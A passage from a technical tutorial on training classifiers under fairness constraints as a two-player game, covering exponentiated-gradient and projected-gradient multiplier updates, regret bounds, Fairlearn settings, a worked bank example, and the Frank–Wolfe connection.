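R/T ≤ 2GB √(log(m + 1)/T).

This choice requires knowing T in advance. A user with a target accuracy ν can instead set η = ν/(2G²B), which reaches the target within 4G²B² log(m + 1)/ν² rounds. Orabona's textbook covers a version of exponentiated gradient that needs neither T nor ν.

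Freund and Schapire's algorithm is the same update in different notation. It multiplies each option's weight by β raised to the power of that option's loss, so η is log(1/β). Lecture notes from Princeton University give the tuning β = 1/(1 + √(2 log n / T)) for n options and losses between 0 and 1.

### Projected gradient ascent

The second standard update changes the multipliers directly, using the additive rule from the bank example with a step size and a cap.

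1. Set every λₖ to zero.
2. Train a best response hₜ.
3. Add ηgₖ(hₜ) to each λₖ, then replace negative values with zero.
4. If the total exceeds B, subtract the same amount from every multiplier, again replacing negative values with zero. Choose the amount so that the total becomes exactly B. Return to step 2.

Together, steps 3 and 4 move the multipliers to the nearest allowed point, called the projection. Scaling all the multipliers down by a common factor would also keep them within the cap, but it generally gives a different point, so the proof below would not apply.

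Write gₜ for the list of violations in round t, and let D be the largest Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares) that such a list can have. For any fixed λ,

‖λₜ₊₁ − λ‖² ≤ ‖λₜ − λ‖² − 2η(λ − λₜ)·gₜ + η²D².

The product (λ − λₜ)·gₜ is the regret of round t against λ. A round with high regret therefore pulls the multipliers towards λ. The squared distance is at most B² at the start and cannot fall below zero, which limits how often this can happen. Summing over the rounds gives

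R ≤ B²/(2η) + ηD²T/2.

With η = B/(D√T), the bound on R/T is BD/√T. Cotter and colleagues use a smaller step, B/(D√(2T)), and prove a bound larger by a factor of √2.

Zinkevich proved in 2003 that online gradient steps have low regret against every fixed alternative. *Exact-Form Regret for Gradient Descent, Mirror Descent and Follow-the-Regularized-Leader* (Soleymani, Farina and Jaillet, 2026) shows that these steps also have low regret against many alternatives that vary with the player's current choice. The saddle-point proof needs only low regret against fixed alternatives, so the additional guarantee does not make the gap any smaller.

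### Choosing between the two

If every one of the m violations can be as large as G at once, D is G√m. Both bounds are then a multiple of GB/√T:

| Constraints m | Exponentiated gradient, 2√log(m + 1) | Gradient ascent, √m |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 5.3 | 32 |

For 100 constraints, the factor that depends on m is 2√log 101, about 4.3, for exponentiated gradient and √100 = 10 for gradient ascent. The number of rounds needed grows with the square of this factor, so gradient ascent needs about 5.4 times as many rounds for the same guarantee. For ten constraints or fewer, the bounds are too close to settle the choice.

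The √m factor is often larger than necessary. When a constraint has slack and its multiplier is zero, step 3 of gradient ascent returns the multiplier to zero, so the constraint can be left out of D. If at most four of 100 constraints are violated or have positive multipliers in any round, D is at most 2G. The coefficient for gradient ascent then drops from 10 to 2, below the 4.3 for exponentiated gradient. Exponentiated gradient is the safer choice when many constraints may count toward D at once.

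The two updates also start from opposite ends. Gradient ascent starts with no penalties, while exponentiated gradient starts with a total of Bm/(m + 1), which for 100 constraints is 99% of the cap. The difference is visible in the invented bank after 100 rounds with one constraint, B = 4, G = 0.10 and the step sizes above:

| | Exponentiated gradient | Gradient ascent | Exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|
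| Approval gap | 3.15 points | 5.25 points | 5 points |
| Error | 17.9% | 16.5% | 16.7% |
| Average multiplier | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Saddle-point gap | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0 |
| Guaranteed saddle-point gap | 0.067 | 0.040 | |

Exponentiated gradient starts at λ = 2, and the learner picks the cautious model b for 39 rounds before λ falls below 2/3. The final average includes those rounds, so the mixture is stricter than necessary. Gradient ascent starts with the lax model a and ends slightly over the limit.

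A user with many constraints can start exponentiated gradient with smaller multipliers by giving the spare coordinate an initial weight of m instead of 1, which leaves half of the cap unused in the first round. The proof still works with log(2m) in place of log(m + 1). For 100 constraints, this raises the term from 4.6 to 5.3.

### How many rounds the theorem asks for

For demographic parity with |A| groups, Agarwal and colleagues have 2|A| constraints, and they take G to be at most 2. Their worst-case number of rounds is

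16B² log(2|A| + 1)/ν².

With two groups, B = 10 and ν = 0.01, this is 1,600 × 1.609/0.0001, or about 26 million rounds. Each round trains a model, so at one second per model the run would take 298 days. The count is high because the step size is 0.000125, so even a violation of 2 raises a constraint's weight by only 0.025% per round. With B = 100, as in the earlier example of 10,000 training records, the count rises to 2.6 billion.

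A user can lower the count before running anything. If the tolerance is 5 points, no violation or slack in these constraints can exceed 1.05, and setting G to 1.05 reduces the count from 26 million to 7.1 million. Lowering B from 10 to 4, the value derived earlier for the bank, then reduces it to 1.1 million. The number of groups matters much less, since going from two groups to 20 multiplies the count by only 2.3.

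Practical software stops far earlier. Fairlearn, a Python library that implements Agarwal and colleagues' method, runs at most 50 rounds by default. For two groups, B = 10 and G = 1.05, the theorem bounds the saddle-point gap after 50 rounds by 3.8, which is too loose to be useful because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

Short runs can still give good results, partly because the theorem covers any opponent, even one that picks violations to mislead the multiplier player, and a learner minimising the Lagrangian is much more predictable. Fairlearn also stops as soon as the measured gap falls below a threshold, which by default it sets from the statistical uncertainty in the classification error. After each round it also reoptimises the mixture over all the models trained so far, whereas the theorem covers only the equal-weight average. In the notebook *demo exponentiated gradient reduction sklearn*,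 a run called the training routine 29 times out of a permitted 50 and reached a test accuracy of 83.4%, within 3 points of the unconstrained model. Its average odds error, which measures the differences between groups in true-positive and false-positive rates, was about 0.024 for sex and 0.025 for race.

The formula therefore predicts running time poorly. It is more useful for seeing how a change in B, ν or the scale of the constraints would affect running time. The measured gap shows how far a particular run has progressed. Rates faster than 1/√T are possible under extra conditions.

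### When the learner's response is only nearly the best

Few training routines find the exact minimum of the Lagrangian. Suppose each hₜ comes within α of it, so that L(hₜ, λₜ) ≤ L(Q, λₜ) + α for every Q. Step 1 of the proof then has an extra α on its right-hand side, and nothing else changes:

gap ≤ R/T + α.

Cotter and colleagues prove this for projected gradient ascent. More rounds shrink the first term but don't change α. For the bank with B = 4 and multipliers near 2/3, an α of 0.01 allows up to 0.3 percentage points of violation, no matter how many rounds are run.

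If the error varies from round to round, its average replaces α. Early training can therefore be rough, as long as later rounds are accurate enough to bring the average down.

A larger cap B can increase α. High multipliers put large weights on some training examples, and if a routine's weighted error exceeds the minimum by 1% of the total weight, α grows with that total. Raising B to tighten the constraints may therefore require better training.

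The measured saddle-point gap is not a reliable check for this error, because the program normally computes the gap with the same imperfect routine. If that routine returns a value 0.02 above the true minimum of L(Q, λ̄), the measured gap is 0.02 too small.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) gives an example from warehouse operations. The learner is a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns the value of each possible action, and projected gradient steps adjust the multipliers. The network's response is approximate. The program can also only estimate the policy's performance by averaging over a finite number of episodes, and the error in this estimate affects the multiplier player.

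### Violations estimated from samples

A classifier's constraint violations on a fixed training set can be computed exactly. But when the data set is too large to scan each round, or the learner is a policy acting in a random environment, the multiplier player has to update from estimates of the violations.

Random errors largely cancel over many rounds if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value, given everything up to that point, is the true violation of hₜ. Cotter and colleagues show that projected gradient ascent keeps its 1/√T rate in this case. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average regret is at most

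2BD √((1 + 16 log(1/δ))/T),

where D now bounds the length of the estimated list of violations. For δ = 0.05 the coefficient of BD/√T is 14, compared with 1.4 in their bound for exact violations. The guarantee thus takes about 98 times as many rounds, although the constant comes from a worst-case inequality and typical noise costs less.

Errors that repeat in every round do not average out. If every estimate is off by up to b in the same direction, the algorithm solves a slightly different problem, and the saddle-point gap can grow by as much as 2Bb, however long the run. With B = 4 and b = 0.01, that is 0.08. Reusing one small sample in every round causes this kind of error, so the program should draw a new sample after training each model.

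If a group makes up 2% of the records, a random batch of 64 contains none of its members 27% of the time, so that batch can't be used to estimate the group's approval rate. Drawing a fixed number of records from each group for every batch avoids this problem.

### When both players run no-regret algorithms

A learner that cannot afford a full training run in each round can take one small step instead. It then has regret of its own. Writing R₁ for the learner's regret and R₂ for the multiplier player's, the proof gives

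gap ≤ (R₁ + R₂)/T.

*Parameter-free Gradient Temporal Difference Learning* (2021) calls this result the folk theorem. The theorem includes the earlier cases because an exact best response makes R₁ zero or negative, and a response within α of the best makes R₁ at most αT.

Cotter and colleagues analyse the version where both players take gradient steps from noisy estimates. The gap still shrinks like 1/√T, and the bound on it has one term for each player. The learner's term is proportional to the maximum allowed length of its parameter vector times the maximum length of its gradient. That gradient includes every constraint's gradient multiplied by λₖ, so a large B slows the learner as well as the multiplier player.

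Each round takes far less computation than a training run, but the guarantee requires the loss and the constraints to be convex in the model's parameters. Approval rates aren't convex even for a linear classifier. A rate changes only when some applicant's decision flips, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the learner no direction to move in. A best-responding learner doesn't need convexity because the proof requires only that its answer be good, however the training routine finds it.

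## Training the best response and running the loop

Updating the multipliers takes a few lines of arithmetic, so almost all the computing time goes into the learner's best response. For a classifier with limits on its approval rates, computing that response is an ordinary training job. The multipliers determine each training record's weight and sometimes change its label, and a standard routine then trains the classifier on the modified data.

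### From multipliers to weights and labels

Write 1 for a borrower who repaid and for a decision to approve, and 0 for a default and for a refusal. The bank limits the difference between two groups' approval rates to 5 points in either direction, with multipliers λ₊ and λ₋ on the two constraints. The Lagrangian is

error + λ(rate₁ − rate₂) − 0.05(λ₊ + λ₋), with λ = λ₊ − λ₋.

The last term is the same for every model, so only the net multiplier λ affects the learner's choice.

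The other two terms split into one cost per record. With n records, each wrong decision adds 1/n to the error. If group 1 holds a share p₁ of the records, approving one of its members raises rate₁ by 1/(p₁n) and adds λ/(p₁n) to the Lagrangian. Approving a member of group 2 subtracts λ/(p₂n). Multiplying everything by n gives a cost C⁰ for refusing each applicant and a cost C¹ for approving them:

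| | C⁰ (refuse) | C¹ (approve) |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, repaid | 1 | λ/p₁ |
| Group 1, defaulted | 0 | 1 + λ/p₁ |
| Group 2, repaid | 1 | −λ/p₂ |
| Group 2, defaulted | 0 | 1 − λ/p₂ |

Agarwal and colleagues compare each group with the overall approval rate, so in their version the loss from approving a member of group a changes by λₐ/pₐ minus the sum of all the groups' net multipliers. In both versions the changes average zero over the data. A larger multiplier raises the loss from approval in one group and lowers it in the other. For equalized odds the formula has the same form, with a separate multiplier and share for each combination of group and outcome.

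Most training routines expect labels and weights rather than pairs of costs. The conversion is

- label 1 if C⁰ ≥ C¹, and 0 otherwise;
- weight |C⁰ − C¹|.

Each record's label is the decision with the lower cost, and its weight is the difference between the two costs, |C⁰ − C¹|. A model's total cost is therefore the sum of the lower costs, which is the same for every model, plus the total weight of the records where its decision differs from the label. So the model with the lowest weighted error also has the lowest Lagrangian.

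Suppose group 2 makes up 20% of the records and λ = 0.3. Approval then costs 0.375 more in group 1 and 1.5 less in group 2:

| | C⁰ | C¹ | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, repaid | 1 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Group 1, defaulted | 0 | 1.375 | 0 | 1.375 |
| Group 2, repaid | 1 | −1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Group 2, defaulted | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The label in the last row has changed, so defaulters in group 2 now count as people to approve. This happens whenever λ exceeds the group's share of the records. The program uses the new labels only for training and still measures error against the original ones.

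Small groups can receive very large weights. With λ = 4 and a group that holds 2% of the records, the change in cost is 200, and a few records can dominate the fit. Rescaling the weights to sum to n in each round also helps, because otherwise a routine that penalises complexity would apply a weaker penalty, relative to the data, as the multipliers grow. Rescaling does not change which model has the lowest weighted error.

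The protected attribute enters only through the costs, so the bank needs it for training but not to score new applicants. The error can also be a weighted sum of mistakes instead of a count. A bank that loses five times as much on a default as on a missed loan can keep the cost of a bad approval at 1 and lower the cost of a wrong refusal to 0.2.

Other kinds of constraint reduce to costs in the same way. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, ask people to compare pairs of individuals and turn the answers into constraints, such as requiring that Alice be at least as likely as Bob to get a loan. The cost of approving a person then rises by the sum of the multipliers on pairs where that person must not be favoured, and falls by the sum on pairs where they must not be disfavoured. *Fair Regression* (2019) handles numerical predictions by adding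 a threshold to each record's features and training a classifier to decide whether the prediction should reach that threshold. Boubekraoui (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, extends the multiplier update itself to tasks with more than two classes.

### Which training routines can do the job

The theory assumes a best-response oracle, a routine that always finds the model with the lowest weighted error. No fast routine is guaranteed to do this because, as Jung and colleagues point out, minimising classification error is computationally hard in the worst case, even for linear classifiers without constraints. They prove that the constrained problem needs only a modest number of oracle calls, and then use a fast heuristic in place of the oracle.

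Agarwal and colleagues used the logistic regression and gradient-boosted decision trees in scikit-learn, a Python library. Both accept weights directly and minimise a smooth substitute for the error. *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025) used XGBoost, a library for boosted trees, in the same way. According to Fairlearn's *Mitigation*, a base learner needs a `fit` method that takes sample weights and a `predict` method. The learner needs no information about the constraints. Since Fairlearn's *v0.13.0*, the inputs may also have more than two dimensions, so a record can be an image rather than a row of numbers.

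Another heuristic predicts the costs instead of the labels. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) fits one linear regression to the cost of predicting 0 (C⁰) and another to the cost of predicting 1 (C¹), then gives each new record the prediction with the lower estimated cost. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) fits a single regression to the difference C¹ − C⁰ and uses the sign of the estimate to make the decision. Least squares is convex whatever the signs of the costs, so it can be solved reliably, whereas logistic regression can become non-convex if a program keeps the original labels and allows negative weights. The drawback of cost regression is that it has to fit the size of every cost, even for records where the decision is obvious.

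*How to Use Heuristics for Differential Privacy* (2018) distinguishes heuristics that can certify their answers from those that cannot. A certifiable heuristic, such as an integer-programming solver that stops only after proving optimality, may fail to return a solution but never returns a wrong one. Logistic regression and boosted trees do not prove that their solutions minimize classification error.

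With an uncertified routine, the user still knows whether the limits hold on the training data, because the program measures the mixture's error and violations there. But the user loses the guarantee that no other mixture would be much more accurate. As the last section showed, the learner's shortfall adds directly to the saddle-point gap, and computing the gap with the same weak routine can underestimate it.

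A cruder lower bound on the true minimum does not depend on the routine. A classifier's cost on each record is at least min(C⁰, C¹), so the average of min(C⁰, C¹) over all records, minus the part of the Lagrangian that is the same for every model, cannot exceed the true minimum. This bound may be close for a flexible model that can nearly memorise its data, but it is usually too loose to help for a linear classifier.

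In practice, heuristics often suffice. Jung and colleagues ran their algorithm on the COMPAS data with constraints from 43 people and found that it converged quickly without a true oracle. Cotter and colleagues prove their guarantees assuming an oracle but train with stochastic gradient descent.

Since the weights change gradually, each training run can start from the previous round's parameters. This warm start is safe for logistic regression, because the fitted model does not depend on the starting point. It saves little computation with boosted trees, because the trees grown on old weights stay in the ensemble. It is risky with a neural network, because the best response can change abruptly. In the invented bank example, the best response switches from model a to model b as λ passes 2/3, and a few gradient steps from a may not reach b.

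The program can guard against this by storing every trained model with its error and violations. Computing a stored model's Lagrangian at new multipliers then takes one line of arithmetic. If an old model has a lower Lagrangian than the newly trained one, the program should use the old model for that round, and the user should suspect the training routine.

### A run by hand

This example reuses the invented bank but doubles the approval gaps and the limit, which shortens the arithmetic and halves the optimal multiplier. Model A has an error of 0.10 and an approval gap of 0.30. Model B has an error of 0.20 and no gap. The limit is 0.10, so A's violation is 0.20 and B's is −0.10.

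The best mixture uses A with probability 1/3 and has an error of 0.1667. The optimal multiplier is λ\* = 1/3. The best single model that meets the limit is B, with an error of 0.20.

The multiplier player uses projected gradient ascent with a step size of 1, starting λ at 0 and capping it at 1. In each round, the learner picks the model with the lower Lagrangian, and the multiplier player adds that model's violation to λ.

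| Round | λ | Lagrangian of A | Lagrangian of B | Learner's choice | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | A | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.18 | A | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.16 | B | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.17 | A | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.15 | B | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.16 | B | 0.3 |

Round 7 begins with λ = 0.3, as round 4 did. From then on, λ cycles through 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 forever, and the learner repeats A, B, B.

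After nine rounds the learner has played A four times and B five times. The equal-weight mixture has an error of (4 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.20)/9 = 0.1556 and exceeds the limit by (4 × 0.20 − 5 × 0.10)/9 = 0.0333. The average multiplier is 1/3. To find the saddle-point gap, let each player respond to the other's average:

- The multiplier player puts the full cap of 1 on the violated limit, for a Lagrangian of 0.1556 + 0.0333 = 0.1889.
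- The learner faces λ = 1/3, where both models have a Lagrangian of 0.1667.

The gap is 0.1889 − 0.1667 = 0.0222. Here is the same calculation for longer runs:

| Rounds | Error | Excess violation | Average λ | Saddle-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1556 | 0.0333 | 0.333 | 0.0222 |
| 30 | 0.1633 | 0.0100 | 0.380 | 0.0113 |
| 300 | 0.1663 | 0.0010 | 0.398 | 0.0071 |
| 3,000 | 0.1666 | 0.0001 | 0.400 | 0.0067 |

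The excess violation follows a simple rule. In each round λ rises by the step size times the violation, so after T rounds the next λ equals the step size times the sum of all the violations. Dividing gives

average violation = (next λ)/(step × T).

After 9 rounds this is 0.3/9 = 0.0333, and after 30 it is 0.3/30 = 0.0100. The rule is exact as long as λ starts at zero and the update never cuts λ off at zero or at the cap. If λ is cut off at zero, the formula overstates the true violation, and if it is cut off at the cap, the formula understates it.

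### Why the step has to shrink

The violation keeps falling, but the saddle-point gap levels off near 0.0067 because of the average multiplier. λ takes the values 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 in every cycle, so its average approaches 0.4 instead of 1/3. The learner's best response to 0.4 is B, which gives a Lagrangian of 0.16, while the value of the game is 0.1667. Running the loop longer does not remove this difference of 0.0067.

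A step of 0.1 makes the cycle ten times smaller. λ eventually moves between 0.33 and 0.35, and the gap levels off near 0.0007. But progress is slow at first, because the learner plays A for the first 17 rounds while λ climbs. By the rule above, reducing the violation to one point takes 30 rounds with a step of 1 and 330 with a step of 0.1.

Starting with the large step and then cutting it combines the advantages. The table gives the saddle-point gap for all three choices:

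| Rounds | Step 1 | Step 0.1 | Step 1, cut to 0.1 after 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.0113 | 0.0924 | 0.0113 |
| 300 | 0.0071 | 0.0080 | 0.0024 |
| 3,000 | 0.0067 | 0.0013 | 0.0008 |

With D = 0.2, the formula from the last section, cap/(D√T), gives a step of 0.91 for 30 rounds and 0.091 for 3,000. A user who doesn't know the number of rounds in advance can replace T with the current round number, or reduce the step whenever the gap stops falling.

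The mixture can be good even when the gap has stopped shrinking. After 3,000 rounds with a step of 1, the mixture's error and violation are both within 0.0001 of the optimum. Nearly all of the remaining gap comes from λ̄, the average multiplier, which the bank will never deploy. In a real problem, though, the optimal error is unknown, so the bank would have to find better multipliers to confirm that its mixture is this good.

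### Reoptimising over the models found so far

Equal weights are rarely the best way to combine the trained models. By round 3 of the run above, the program has found both A and B, and it could solve for the right proportions directly. With models h₁, …, h_N in store, it solves a linear program for their probabilities q₁, …, q_N and the worst violation s:

minimise Σᵢ qᵢf(hᵢ) + cap × s

subject to Σᵢ qᵢgₖ(hᵢ) ≤ s for every constraint k, with Σᵢ qᵢ = 1, every qᵢ ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0.

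The solver returns the probabilities and also a multiplier for each constraint. Together they form an exact saddle point of the game in which the learner may use only the stored models. In round 3 of the worked run, the solver gives A a probability of 1/3 and λ = 1/3, and the saddle-point gap is zero. The simple average has not reached this saddle point after 3,000 rounds.

The linear program is small, with one variable per stored model plus one for s, and it needs no new training. It can still miss the answer because a model outside the store may be better. To check, the algorithm trains a best response to the linear program's multipliers. If the new model has a much lower Lagrangian than the mixture, the gap is large, and the new model is added to the store for the next attempt.

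Fairlearn's *exponentiated_gradient.py*, from an early version of the library, puts this step inside the exponentiated gradient loop. Each round goes as follows.

1. Compute the multipliers from the scores and train a best response.
2. Compute the gap for the equal-weight mixture and the average multipliers.
3. From the second round on, solve the linear program and compute the gap for its solution.
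4. Keep whichever of the two solutions has the smaller gap. Stop if that gap is below the threshold `nu` and the run has passed a minimum number of rounds.
5. At widening intervals, check whether the best gap of the equal-weight mixtures has fallen by enough since the last check. If it has not, shrink the step.
6. Update the scores.

The code returns the solution from the round with the smallest gap, which may not be the last round. Computing a gap requires training another model, so one round can train three models. `max_iter` limits the number of rounds, so the number of training runs can exceed it.

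In the first round all the multipliers are equal. Demographic parity gives each group one constraint in each direction, so the two constraints cancel in the costs and the first model is the unconstrained one. The code sets `nu` to a constant times the standard deviation of this model's errors divided by √n. With 10,000 records and an error of 16%, the standard deviation divided by √n is 0.37 percentage points.

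Fairlearn's `eps` parameter is easy to misread. In early versions it set both the allowed violation and the cap, which equals 1/`eps`. According to Fairlearn's documentation, it has set only the cap since version 0.5.0, although its description still begins with "Allowed fairness constraint violation". The constraint object's `difference_bound` now sets the allowed violation. A user who sets `eps` to 0.05 to get a 5-point limit gets a cap of 20 and whatever limit the constraint object holds.

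For the original bank with two groups of equal size, a 5-point limit on the gap between the groups means a `difference_bound` of 0.025, because the library compares each group with the overall rate. That comparison halves every violation and so doubles the multipliers. The cap of 4 derived earlier becomes 8, so `eps` should be 1/8, or 0.125. The default `eps` of 0.01 gives a cap of 100.

### Measuring the gap and deciding when to stop

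The upper side of the gap is the mixture's error plus the cap times its worst violation, or just the error if the mixture meets every limit, so computing it needs no training. The lower side is the lowest Lagrangian value the learner can reach at the average multipliers, which takes one more training run to find. When models are slow to train, the program can compute the lower side every tenth round and add the resulting model to the store.

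The loop also gives a lower bound on the error of the best mixture that meets the limits, without extra training. In every round the learner minimises the Lagrangian at that round's multipliers, and this minimum cannot exceed that error. The program can therefore keep the highest minimum so far as the bound. In the worked run this is 0.16, which the learner reaches at λ = 0.4 and again at λ = 0.3. After 30 rounds this bound gives a gap of 0.0133, compared with 0.0113 from an extra training run at the average multiplier.

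Agarwal and colleagues decide when to stop by looking at the larger of the two players' possible gains instead of their sum. After 30 rounds of the worked run, the multiplier player could gain 0.0062 and the learner 0.0051, so their measure is 0.0062. Fairlearn reports a gap of this kind as `best_gap_` and guarantees that the error is within `2*best_gap` of the best. The factor of 2 accounts for using the larger gain instead of the sum.

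A single number mixes error and violation, which the user may care about differently. The program can test them separately:

1. The worst violation of the mixture, measured on the training data, is within tolerance.
2. The mixture's error minus the lower bound is within tolerance.

The second difference limits how far the error can exceed that of the best feasible mixture. After 30 rounds, the violation is 0.0100 and the difference is 0.1633 − 0.1620 = 0.0013. A bank that can accept one extra percentage point of approval gap could stop there, knowing that its error is at most 0.13 percentage points too high. The test doesn't involve the cap, so the user doesn't need to convert a gap of 0.0113 into a violation or an excess error.

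Tolerances far below the sampling error of the data waste computation, which is why Fairlearn ties `nu` to the size of the data set.

A run can also end because it reaches its limit on rounds. The early Fairlearn code then returns the best solution it has without a warning, so it helps to compare `best_gap_` with `nu` after every run. The Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction* lists slow convergence and sensitivity to the learning rate and tolerance among the method's limitations.

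### What the plots reveal

Three plots are worth keeping for every run: the multipliers in each round with their running averages, the mixture's error and worst violation, and the two sides of the saddle-point gap. Small changes to the worked example show what common faults look like. In the last row of the table, the training routine fails to find model B and returns a worse one, C, which has an error of 0.23 and no approval gap.

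| After 30 rounds | λ | Error | Excess violation | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, cap 1 | Cycles between 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.163 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| Step 10, cap 1 | Jumps between 0 and 1 | 0.150 | 0.05 | 0.050 |
| Step 1, cap 0.2 | Stays at 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| Step 1, cap 1, weak learner | Cycles between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.178 | 0.02 | 0.015 |

With a step of 10, λ hits the cap after one round of A and returns to zero after one round of B. The learner therefore uses each model half the time, and the violation stays at 5 points indefinitely. The same failure occurs when both players play best responses. Some cycling is normal, but if the swings stay the same size while the gap stops falling, the step needs to be smaller. Large swings between zero and the cap are the extreme case.

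When the step is too small, λ rises steadily without turning down, and the upper side of the gap falls slowly as the early rounds lose weight in the average. The run with a step of 0.1 behaves this way for its first 17 rounds.

The run with a cap of 0.2 has the smallest measured gap in the table but the worst model. λ reaches the cap in the second round and stays there, A remains the best response, and the violation stays at 20 points. A program that checks only the gap would stop early and report success. The problem is visible in the plot of λ, which is flat at the cap. Doubling the cap, as described earlier, shows whether the cause is a low cap or a conflict between limits.

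The weak learner is the hardest fault to detect because the multiplier in its run cycles normally, the violation is falling, and the measured gap of 0.015 is close to that of the sound run. But the true gap is 0.045, because model B has a Lagrangian of 0.153 at the average multiplier, compared with 0.183 for C. More rounds would bring the error to 0.187, two percentage points above the optimum.

The simplest test for this fault is to train again at the average multipliers with more effort, such as several random starts or a larger model budget, and see whether the Lagrangian drops. The routine is also certainly weak if its best response has a higher Lagrangian than the mixture, since a true best response can never do worse than the mixture.

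With one constraint, a plot of each model's violation against the λ that produced it gives another check. Suppose h is a best response to λ and h′ to a larger λ′. Then L(h, λ) ≤ L(h′, λ) and L(h′, λ′) ≤ L(h, λ′). Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the losses leaves

(λ′ − λ)(g(h′) − g(h)) ≤ 0,

so the violation cannot rise when the multiplier does. True best responses therefore trace a staircase that only goes down. In the worked run it drops from 0.20 to −0.10 at λ = 1/3. A point that lies above an earlier step means that training failed in at least one of the two rounds. With several constraints, the program can run the same test on any pair of rounds by multiplying the change in each multiplier by the change in its violation and adding up the products, which should never give a positive total.

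The staircase can look perfect even when the training routine is weak. The learner that finds C instead of B also drops from 0.20 to −0.10, but at λ = 0.43. It makes the same mistake every time, so only a better training routine would reveal it.

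## Getting faster convergence, and the limits on speed

The multiplier updates described so far shrink the saddle-point gap at a rate of 1/√T over T rounds, so reaching a gap of 0.01 takes about 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants. This rate holds even against a worst-case opponent, but the learner rarely behaves like one. Faster convergence is possible if the payoff has curvature in the multipliers, or if each player's moves change little from one round to the next.

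### Curvature on the multiplier side

Follow-the-leader plays whatever would have done best on all past rounds. Because the Lagrangian is linear in the multipliers, this rule keeps jumping between extremes. In the last section's worked example, model A exceeds the limit by 0.20, model B stays 0.10 below it, and λ is capped at 1. Follow-the-leader repeatedly cycles λ through 0, 1, 1, and each cycle loses 0.2 compared with leaving λ at zero.

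Now subtract (μ/2)‖λ‖² from the Lagrangian, where ‖λ‖² is the sum of the squared multipliers. The payoff becomes strongly concave, which means that it curves downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature μ. Away from the cap, follow-the-leader then has a simple formula:

λₖ = (average violation of constraint k so far)/μ, or zero if the average is negative.

Round t changes the average by order 1/t, so the multipliers automatically move less in later rounds. If G bounds the length of the payoff's gradient, round t moves λ by about G/(μt) and adds about G²/(μt) to the regret. The sum of 1/t over T rounds is about log T, so the total regret is of order G² log T/μ. Wang, Abernethy and Levy (2021) prove a bound of this form in *No-Regret Dynamics in the Fenchel Game*. Dividing by T gives a rate of log T/T instead of 1/√T.

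The extra term also moves the saddle point. At the new saddle point, each constraint with a positive multiplier exceeds its limit by μλₖ. In the worked example, μ = 0.03 and the multiplier is 1/3, so the excess is one percentage point. After 30 rounds, the learner has picked A 11 times and the mixture exceeds the limit by exactly this amount, and more rounds do not remove the excess.

Adding curvature only to speed up convergence does not improve the worst-case rate. The extra term changes the Lagrangian by up to μB²/2, so an accuracy of ε requires μ to be about ε/B². The number of rounds is roughly 1/(με), which then becomes B²/ε², the same slow rate as without the extra term. Curvature does help when it is already part of the problem, as in resilient constrained learning. This method loosens the constraints with a quadratic penalty of strength β, which gives exactly this Lagrangian with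 μ = 1/β.

### The Fenchel game and the Frank–Wolfe method

Follow-the-leader against a best response turns out to be a well-known optimisation algorithm. Suppose the task is to minimise a convex function F over a bounded convex set K, and F is L-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. The Fenchel conjugate of F is

F\*(y) = max over x of (x·y − F(x)).

Wang and colleagues define the Fenchel game by the payoff x·y − F\*(y), which the x-player minimises and the y-player maximises. For any fixed x, the y-player's largest possible payoff is F(x), so the x in a saddle point minimises F. If F is L-smooth, its conjugate F\* has curvature of at least 1/L, so the payoff is strongly concave in y without any added term.

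Give round t the weight t, and write x̄ₜ for the weighted average of x₁, …, xₜ. Each round goes as follows.

1. The y-player follows the leader. The weighted sum of its past payoffs is proportional to x̄ₜ₋₁·y − F\*(y), and the maximiser of that expression is yₜ = ∇F(x̄ₜ₋₁).
2. The x-player sees yₜ and best responds with the xₜ in K that minimises x·∇F(x̄ₜ₋₁).
3. The average becomes x̄ₜ = (1 − 2/(t + 1))x̄ₜ₋₁ + (2/(t + 1))xₜ.

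The resulting algorithm is the Frank–Wolfe method of 1956, which at each step computes the gradient at the current point, minimises the linear approximation over K, and moves part of the way towards the minimiser.

The game also supplies the convergence rate. The best-responding x-player has no positive regret. For the y-player, the weighted version of the follow-the-leader bound is

Σₜ 2t²‖xₜ − x̄ₜ₋₁‖² / ((1/L) × (1 + 2 + … + t)),

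because xₜ − x̄ₜ₋₁ is the gradient of its payoff at yₜ. If d is the diameter of K, each term is at most 4Ld², and the sum is at most 4Ld²T. Dividing by the total weight, T(T + 1)/2, gives

F(x̄_T) − min F ≤ 8Ld²/(T + 1).

Equal weights would leave a log T factor in the bound. Weights that grow with t remove it by reducing the influence of the early rounds, which are based on little information. Wang and colleagues note that Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan had already applied weighted regret to the Lagrangian of a convex constrained problem and obtained a rate of 1/T.

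For constrained learning, let F(Q) be the mixture's loss plus the sum of its squared violations divided by 2μ, counting only positive violations. The Fenchel game of this F is the Lagrangian with the quadratic term, and L is 1/μ. In round t, Frank–Wolfe sets each multiplier to the current mixture's violation divided by μ, trains one best response with the same routine as before, and gives it probability 2/(t + 1) in the mixture.

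Other pairs of players reproduce other classical methods:

| y-player | x-player | Resulting method | Error after T rounds |
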